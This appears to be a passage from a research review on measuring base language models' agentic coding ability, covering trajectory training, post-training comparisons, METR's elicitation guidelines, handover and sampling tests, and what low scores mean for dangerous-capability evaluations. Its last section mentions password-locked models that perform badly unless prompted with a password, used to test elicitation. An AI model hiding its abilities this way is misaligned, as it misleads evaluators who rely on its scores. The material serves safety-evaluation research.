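The two explanations also overlap, because a trajectory is a long text whose important facts may be far apart. *TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned trajectories into exercises in using long texts. The model had to find one passage among many similar ones, combine facts from several sources, or work out what a file contained after a series of edits. After the same fine-tuning, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of these exercises did better than versions trained on the same number of tokens from ordinary trajectories. A model can therefore learn from trajectories, among other things, how to keep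 track of information over a long run.

### Models tested without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning teaches a model to act as an agent, so scores taken afterward don't show what the earlier training achieved by itself. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports a more direct test, starting from two Qwen2.5 base models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Part of the training data was about 74,000 trajectories that another model had produced in SWE-agent, three-quarters of which failed the tests. The rest came from pull requests, which are proposed code changes. The researchers arranged each pull request in the order an agent would work, with the reported issue first, then the relevant files, then the edits.

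They tested some of the resulting models on SWE-bench Verified without any fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of bugs repaired.

| Training data | Tokens | 32-billion model | 72-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 4.5 billion | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| Trajectories and Python pull requests | 46.4 billion | 49.9 | 54.8 |

Without fine-tuning, the models could work as agents only if their training had included trajectories. Training on pull requests alone was not enough, even when their contents were arranged in the order an agent would work. This fits what happened with the Tencent model, where instruction data made the commands valid but most of the improvement in repairs came with trajectories.

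Training on pull requests as well as the trajectories raised the scores by 6 to 8 points. Both versions had learned SWE-agent's format from the same trajectories, so the pull requests probably helped the models find better repairs. But the version trained on pull requests also saw ten times as many tokens, so the amount of training may have mattered too.

These models barely count as untuned, since they were trained on records of the same scaffold that the test used. Text length is again a confounder, because the trajectories ran to 128,000 tokens and the pull requests to only 32,000.

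The two projects also treated tool output differently. *daVinci-Dev* used no loss mask in this phase, so its models learned to predict tool results as well as actions. Singhal and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that, after fine-tuning, the model trained with tool results masked repaired 37.8% of bugs, while the model trained without the mask repaired 27.5%. They suggest that predicting long, noisy output takes capacity away from learning the agent's own actions. The *daVinci-Dev* scores show that a model can learn to act without the mask, but the project's models might have learned more with it.

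Two other developers report gains from adding agent data before post-training. In *Youtu-LLM* (2025), training on 340 billion tokens of this data raised the base model's score on APTBench by more than 6%, with diminishing returns as training continued. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports higher Pass@k scores on τ²-Bench, a test of tool use in customer service conversations. Neither result shows how much of the gain came from better formatting rather than better decisions.

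Agents may learn some of what they need from ordinary software records instead. Before fine-tuning their models, Singhal and colleagues tested them on LoCoDiff, in which a model reads a file's edit history and must write out the final version. An agent that loses track of a file's current contents will make faulty edits even if its commands are valid. After 10 billion tokens of training without edit histories, the model reproduced 1.3% of files exactly, compared with 29.8% when edit histories made up half of the training data. But the training documents were laid out much like the test, so part of this gain could come from learning the test's format.

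### Before and after post-training

Qin and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5. The post-trained versions submitted their work more often and left fewer empty patches. They also edited and tested more reliably, as these percentages show.

| Behavior | Qwen, base | Qwen, post-trained | MiMo, base | MiMo, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a valid source edit | 69.99 | 79.41 | 62.12 | 96.34 |
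| Ran tests | 85.90 | 96.80 | 76.80 | 99.77 |
| Made another valid edit after a failed test | 31.80 | 63.78 | 28.28 | 57.27 |
| Changed exactly the same files as the official repair | 44.92 | 61.05 | 57.42 | 72.09 |

Both base models usually ran tests but seldom edited the code again after a failure. Another edit isn't always the right response, since a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the latest edit, but the post-trained versions edited again about twice as often. A base model may treat its own edit as evidence that the bug is fixed, much as it treats its other actions as evidence, though nobody has tested this explanation.

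The base models also had more runs with tests than runs with source code edits. If the figures cover the same runs, each model ran tests but never made a valid source edit in at least about 15% of its runs. Those tests may have been attempts to reproduce the bug, which Yu and colleagues also saw base models do.

Post-training may not account for all of these differences, because only the base models ran in the ASAP scaffold. Its opening steps may have helped them find the right files, while its 30-step limit may have ended some runs before a second edit. The scaffold could explain the gap in Qwen's source edits, which is only 9 points. It is less likely to explain the gap in editing after a failed test, which is about 30 points in both families.

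*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three tests of tool use. The base models ran with a simple prompt and a parser that tolerated loosely formatted tool calls. This setup lowered the post-trained models' scores, so they ran with each test's standard scaffold instead. Using one scaffold for both versions would therefore not necessarily be fairer.

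Even with the tolerant setup, the base models failed more than eight in ten attempts on average. Across eight models, the setup raised the average success rate in a single attempt from 5.59% to 15.63% on a test of multi-turn tool calls, and from 6.32% to 9.73% in the simulated online shop that Yao and colleagues had used for ReAct.

These failures often varied between attempts. Oh and colleagues had both versions of Gemma 4 31B attempt each shopping task 128 times.

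| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model, % of tasks | Post-trained model, % of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Sometimes solved | 87.6 | 30.0 |
| Never solved | 12.4 | 44.0 |

The base model solved most tasks at least once but none every time. The post-trained model was more consistent, including in its failures. The two models again differed in both training and scaffold, but Oh and colleagues found the same general pattern in all four model families they tested.

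### Editing too readily and exploring too long

Two base models with similar scores can fail in different ways. Qin and colleagues looked more closely at the Qwen and MiMo base models, running both three times on each of 100 bugs with the same scaffold.

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | MiMo-V2.5, base |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that repaired the bug | 99 of 300 | 126 of 300 |
| Runs with a patch that failed | 128 of 300 | 73 of 300 |
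| Runs with an empty patch | 73 of 300 | 101 of 300 |
| Share of non-empty patches that were correct | 43.6% | 63.3% |
| Failed patches that broke working behavior | 44 | 20 |
| Failed patches with no change to the product's code | 19 | 5 |
| Typical (median) size of a failed patch | 16 lines | 11 lines |

Qwen edits readily but imprecisely. Qin and colleagues read its failed patches and repeatedly found edits at the wrong level of the program, repairs that covered only part of the required behavior, and changes that were broader than necessary. The invented `mean()` bug can illustrate all three. An edit at the wrong level might catch the error in one program that calls `mean()`, leaving every other caller to crash. A partial repair might check for an empty list but not an empty tuple, another kind of sequence in Python. An overly broad change might return 0 after any error, which would hide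 real mistakes such as a word among the numbers.

MiMo's patches are smaller than Qwen's and more often correct, but MiMo more often produces no patch, in many cases because it keeps exploring without settling on a change. If it had produced patches as often as Qwen and kept its own success rate per patch, it would have repaired about 48% of the bugs instead of 42%. That estimate is probably too high because the bugs it left unpatched were likely harder, which may also explain part of its higher accuracy.

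Other base models also often fail to edit. In the prefill test by Yu and colleagues, nearly half of the readable actions did not edit the repository, although the prompt included an instruction to edit it.

Qin and colleagues propose different training data for the two models. For Qwen, they would pair small, correct patches with alternatives that edit the wrong level or break something else, so the model learns to prefer the precise repair. For MiMo, they would use trajectories that move from a limited search to a specific hypothesis, an edit, a test and a submission. They have not yet trained either model this way.

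## How can a hidden ability be told from a missing one?

When the MiMo base model explores a repository until its steps run out, it may be unable to work out the repair, or it may be able to write the repair but never start. The score is the same in both cases. If the model already has the ability, a better prompt, a better scaffold or light training might bring it out, which researchers call elicitation. If the ability is missing, elicitation won't help, and the model needs more substantial training.

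### METR's three kinds of failure

In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines on elicitation that sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A small amount of training data, a change to the scaffold or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works for almost any kind of task. A real failure has no obvious fix, and it's unclear whether more elicitation would help. A trade-off has an easy fix for one kind of task, but the fix may make the model worse at others.

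| Kind | Examples | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Breaking a simple format; waiting for someone's approval; repeatedly choosing the same unhelpful action | Fix it and run the task again, correct it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | Forgetting the goal; struggling to use information from earlier in the context; misunderstanding a technical topic | Try to reduce it on practice tasks, but count it as a failure in the final test |
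| Trade-off | Giving up on an approach too soon; pursuing a poor approach for too long | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and count what remains as real |

METR gives three signs of a spurious bad habit: an attentive person without special expertise can spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. A base model that always submits before editing would fit this description.

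METR had not yet run a full evaluation using these categories, or confirmed by experiment that the kinds of failure are distinct and respond to fixes as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Some failures are hard to classify. A model that runs one slightly different search after another could have a repetitive habit, which is a spurious failure, or could be pursuing a poor strategy for too long, which is a trade-off. The categories depend on how easy a failure is to fix, and often the only way to find out is to try fixing it. METR's *Resources* page acknowledges that mistakes matter in both directions, since an evaluator will overestimate the model by excusing a real failure and underestimate it by counting a fixable one against it.

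Under the guidelines, evaluators should also give the model at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent before they score it, which an untuned base model has not had. Four other tests offer more direct evidence of what such a model can do.

### Sampling many times

Qin and colleagues report that in the ASAP runs, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 7.38% with one attempt, 12.32% with two, 18.37% with four and 24.20% with eight. Going from four attempts to eight added almost as many points as going from two to four, so the model would probably have repaired more bugs with more attempts. For the bugs it repaired at least once, the model lacked reliability more than ability, unless it had memorized the fixes.

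Repeated failure is harder to interpret. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the highest success rate at which a model would still fail every attempt 5% of the time.

| Failed attempts | Success rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 32 | 9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Eight failures on one task are weak evidence that the model can't do it. Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that no finite number of samples can distinguish an impossible solution from a very unlikely one.

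More attempts don't make up for an unsuitable scaffold. Oh and colleagues gave eight base models 32 attempts at each task in a test of multi-turn tool calls. With the test's standard scaffold, the models solved 15.19% of tasks at least once. With a simple prompt and a tolerant parser, they solved 49.13%. Testing with only the standard scaffold would have missed most of the tasks these models could solve.

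### Handing over at the decisive step

A base model can also take over a stronger model's successful run near its end. Yu and colleagues switch models just before the decisive step, which is the first step after which the code passes the tests. The base model succeeds if its repair passes the tests, even if the repair differs from the stronger model's.

The table compares six base models' cold-start scores with the percentage of tasks they finished at least once in 32 attempts after a handover. The DeepSWE tasks were written for that benchmark, while SWE-bench Verified uses bugs from public projects.

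| Base model | Cold start, 500 SWE-bench Verified bugs, one attempt | Handover, 98 SWE-bench Verified bugs | Handover, 120 DeepSWE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 83.67 | 45.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 79.59 | 40.00 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0 | 83.67 | 26.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 63.27 | 25.00 |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0 | 58.16 | 14.17 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0 | 35.71 | 2.50 |

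DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from no repairs to 82 of 98 bugs. But it also had 32 attempts instead of one, and the 98 included only bugs that a stronger model had already repaired.

Most of the improvement must come from the handover itself, because neither difference can explain the jump. With eight attempts at each bug after the handover, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 67 of the 98, so at least 67 of its 784 attempts succeeded. At that rate, one attempt at each bug would have repaired at least eight on average. From a cold start, it repaired none of the full benchmark's 500 bugs, which include these 98.

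The handover gives the base model a lot of help. By the decisive step, the stronger model has usually found the fault and read the relevant code. It may also have made part of the repair, which stays in the repository. The stronger model's earlier steps show the base model how to format a command. The steer and the prefill then push the base model toward an edit.

For the invented `mean()` bug, the record might already contain the function, the error message and a thought that an empty list causes a division by zero, so the base model would only have to add a check for that case. Doing so would show that it can turn a finished investigation into a working edit, but not that it could have found the bug or recognized when to stop reading and start editing.

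Even Nemotron Nano, the weakest of the six, finished 35 of the 98 bugs, which suggests that many of the remaining edits were easy. It finished only 3 of the 120 DeepSWE tasks. DeepSWE may be harder, but the models may also have seen some of the public SWE-bench fixes in pretraining.

A more informative version would hand over at several points. Qu calls the result a handoff curve. If H(t) is the chance of finishing a task after receiving the first t steps, the benefit of those steps is

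G(t) = H(t) − H(0)

Yu and colleagues measured only one point, late in the run. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a jump after one or two steps would suggest that the model mainly needed an example of the format or help getting started. A jump when the faulty code first appears would suggest that it couldn't find the bug. If the curve stayed near zero until just before the decisive step, the model would have depended on the stronger model for almost everything.

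### Measuring the probability of the correct action

A model may give a good command a fairly high probability and still rarely write it in a usable form. Yu and colleagues therefore also measured how well each base model predicted the stronger model's decisive action. Their measure is bits per byte (BPB):

BPB = −(1/B) × Σⱼ log₂ p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

The sum covers the action's tokens, and B is the action's length in bytes. In ordinary code, one byte is usually one character. Dividing by B makes scores comparable across models that split text into tokens differently. A lower score means the model gives the action a higher probability.

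On one set of runs, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 0.092 bits per byte (BPB) and Nemotron Nano scored 0.149. For a 200-byte action, these scores correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 350,000 and 1 in 930 million, so a small difference in BPB can mean a large difference in probability. These are the probabilities of writing exactly that text. The chance of a successful repair is higher because other edits would also work.

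The main scores leave out formatting, such as the role labels and the brackets and field names around a tool call. Suppose a model needs 20 bits for a 200-byte command and another 40 bits for 40 bytes of unfamiliar formatting. It scores 0.10 bits per byte without the formatting and 0.25 with it, so a model that predicts commands well could score poorly because of the formatting. Leaving out the formatting improved the match with post-trained performance on all three sets of tasks that Yu and colleagues used. The match improved most on SWE-bench Verified, where they think the decisive action often comes before the model has seen many formatted commands. This supports the idea that formatting can hide differences in ability.

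The table shows how closely each test's ranking of ten base models matched the ranking of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. In the multiple-choice test, a model has to pick the decisive action from four options, three of which failed the project's tests.

| Test | Rank correlation, DeepSWE runs | Rank correlation, SWE-bench Verified runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte | 0.964 | 0.915 |
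| Multiple choice | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| Handover, 16 attempts | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Handover, 32 attempts | 0.951 | 0.906 |

With only ten models, small differences between these correlations mean little. The last figure fell because the test had become too easy for the best models, and Nemotron Ultra tied with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A low BPB doesn't show that a model knows which edit will work. When Yu and colleagues chose the option with the lowest BPB in each DeepSWE question, they got 26.9% right on average, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. When the models saw all four options together and reasoned before answering, they got 41.1% right. BPB probably measures familiarity with the kind of code and commands that good agents write. That makes it useful for choosing between checkpoints, but weak evidence that a particular model can repair a particular bug.

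The measurement also leaves out some of the difficulty of a real run. Each token's probability is calculated given the correct earlier tokens, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Giving every model the same light training

Light training can directly teach a model the format and habits of an agent. When Qin and colleagues gave four base models the same light training, Gemma 4 26B-A4B more than doubled its score with ASAP, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained only about 3 points. One explanation is that ASAP had already brought out most of what Qwen could do but left much of Gemma's ability hidden.

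Gemma may also have learned something new. Before training, it repaired 23.0% of the 500 bugs at least once in eight attempts. Afterward, it repaired 31.6% at least once in three attempts, including at least 43 bugs that it had never repaired before training. But the training may instead have brought out skills that ASAP had missed, and the scores are compatible with both explanations.

The comparison also combines the effect of training with the effect of removing ASAP's opening steps from a stronger model, because the trained models ran in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold. Gemma's gain might have been larger with those steps. Qin and colleagues treat the experiment only as a consistency check, and the four models ranked in the same order before and after training.

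METR's guidelines treat a failure as spurious if a small amount of training data can fix it, but that much data can also teach a new ability. Qu trained three small models on an operation F, which moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end. A second operation, G, adds three to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of that sum. The models could not solve problems that combined F and G, even after 100 examples. After 300 examples, they solved between 2% and 9% of new problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised their single-attempt success rate to between 17% and 40%.

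These are toy problems, and the models could presumably already add three to a number. But they had to learn at least when and how to apply G, and a few hundred examples were enough for them to start. A quick improvement therefore doesn't prove that the whole ability was there before.

A cleaner experiment would use training examples from a different field. If a base model learned the agent format from web research tasks and then repaired many more bugs, the training is very unlikely to have taught it how to repair those bugs. A small gain would be less conclusive, because habits such as testing an edit may not carry over from web research.

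### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The same problem has led to a wider dispute about whether post-training with reinforcement learning adds abilities to a base model or only makes its existing solutions more frequent, which is called sharpening. If it only sharpens, sampling the base model many times should reveal roughly what the trained model could do. But even a very large sample from the base model could miss any abilities that training added.

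Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities a model already has. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

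They also checked whether the base models were just guessing. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that one base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. Unlike reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's solutions raised the success rate at every number of attempts. So even if the sharpening account is right, it doesn't limit what a base model can learn from a stronger one.

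The experiments didn't cover agents, and Yue and colleagues suggest that interacting with an environment over many turns might let reinforcement learning add new abilities. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) with a model that searches for information. They gave it 64 attempts at each question before and after training.

| Type of question | Solved before, of 100 | Solved after, of 100 | Newly solved | No longer solved |
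|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, especially on questions where one search depends on another. But the evidence on those questions is only five gains and one loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a fifth of the time. The two kinds of search question together had ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was already post-trained, so this doesn't show what training adds to an untuned base model.

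*KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent trained with reinforcement learning did better with two attempts than its starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, did with sixteen. This is a large improvement, but sixteen attempts are too few to rule out sharpening, in which training makes rare successes frequent. A model that solves a task 1% of the time would fail all sixteen attempts about 85% of the time.

Oh and colleagues found that base models, given enough attempts per task, overtook their post-trained versions in most of the agent tests. In the simulated online shop, the largest Gemma 4 base model needed only about three attempts per task to do so, while the smallest had not caught up after 128. The comparison may favor the base models somewhat, because the post-trained models ran with extended reasoning turned off.

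Some of the disagreement probably comes from where training starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to pretraining checkpoints and found that success on school mathematics rose, whether the models had one attempt or 32. Qu offers an explanation based on three small models that could perform F and G separately almost perfectly but never solved a new problem that combined them. Two of the models never succeeded during training either, so reinforcement learning gave them nothing to learn from. The third had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and after training it solved about half of the new problems.

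Reinforcement learning can apparently build on very rare successes, so a test with no successes in 64 attempts can badly underestimate what the model will do after training. Similarly, among real agents, the post-trained version of MiMo-V2.5 repaired 74% of bugs in a single attempt, while its base model repaired 59.4% at least once in eight attempts, so a base model's success rate over eight attempts is not a safe upper limit on what post-training will achieve.

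### What a low score means for dangerous abilities

If a base model scores zero from a cold start on a hacking test, this shows only that it rarely succeeds in that scaffold with that number of attempts. METR argues that a safety evaluation should measure the abilities people could get from a model with a plausible amount of further work. Someone could fine-tune the model if its developer releases the weights or a thief steals them. Even without the weights, many users may try different prompts and tools.

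Rare successes also matter more here than in ordinary software work, because an attacker usually knows whether a break-in has worked. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. An average score near zero could therefore hide a serious risk if an attacker can easily make many attempts and failures go unnoticed.

A low score is better evidence of a missing ability when the model has had a lot of help. Nemotron Nano scored only 3 out of 120 on DeepSWE, even with 32 attempts and after a stronger model had done most of each task. That is much stronger evidence than the zero it scored when starting tasks from scratch, although malformed commands could still explain some of the failures. The evidence would be even stronger if the model also did poorly after light training and with several scaffolds.

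High scores can also be misread. A model that completes an attack after a handover has not shown that it could carry out the whole attack alone, but it might help someone who has already done the earlier steps. The handover test also needs a successful run to start from, which a human expert would have to provide for an attack that no existing model can complete.

Evaluators can check whether their elicitation method reveals hidden abilities. METR suggests trying it on a password-locked model, which has learned to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. A good method should recover the full score without the password. For base models, an evaluator could try the method on older checkpoints whose post-trained versions are known to have the ability. If it doesn't reveal the ability in those checkpoints, a low score for a new one is little evidence that the ability is missing.

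METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Post-training may do this, so a developer who tests a base checkpoint and plans to post-train it can't make that declaration from the base model's score alone.
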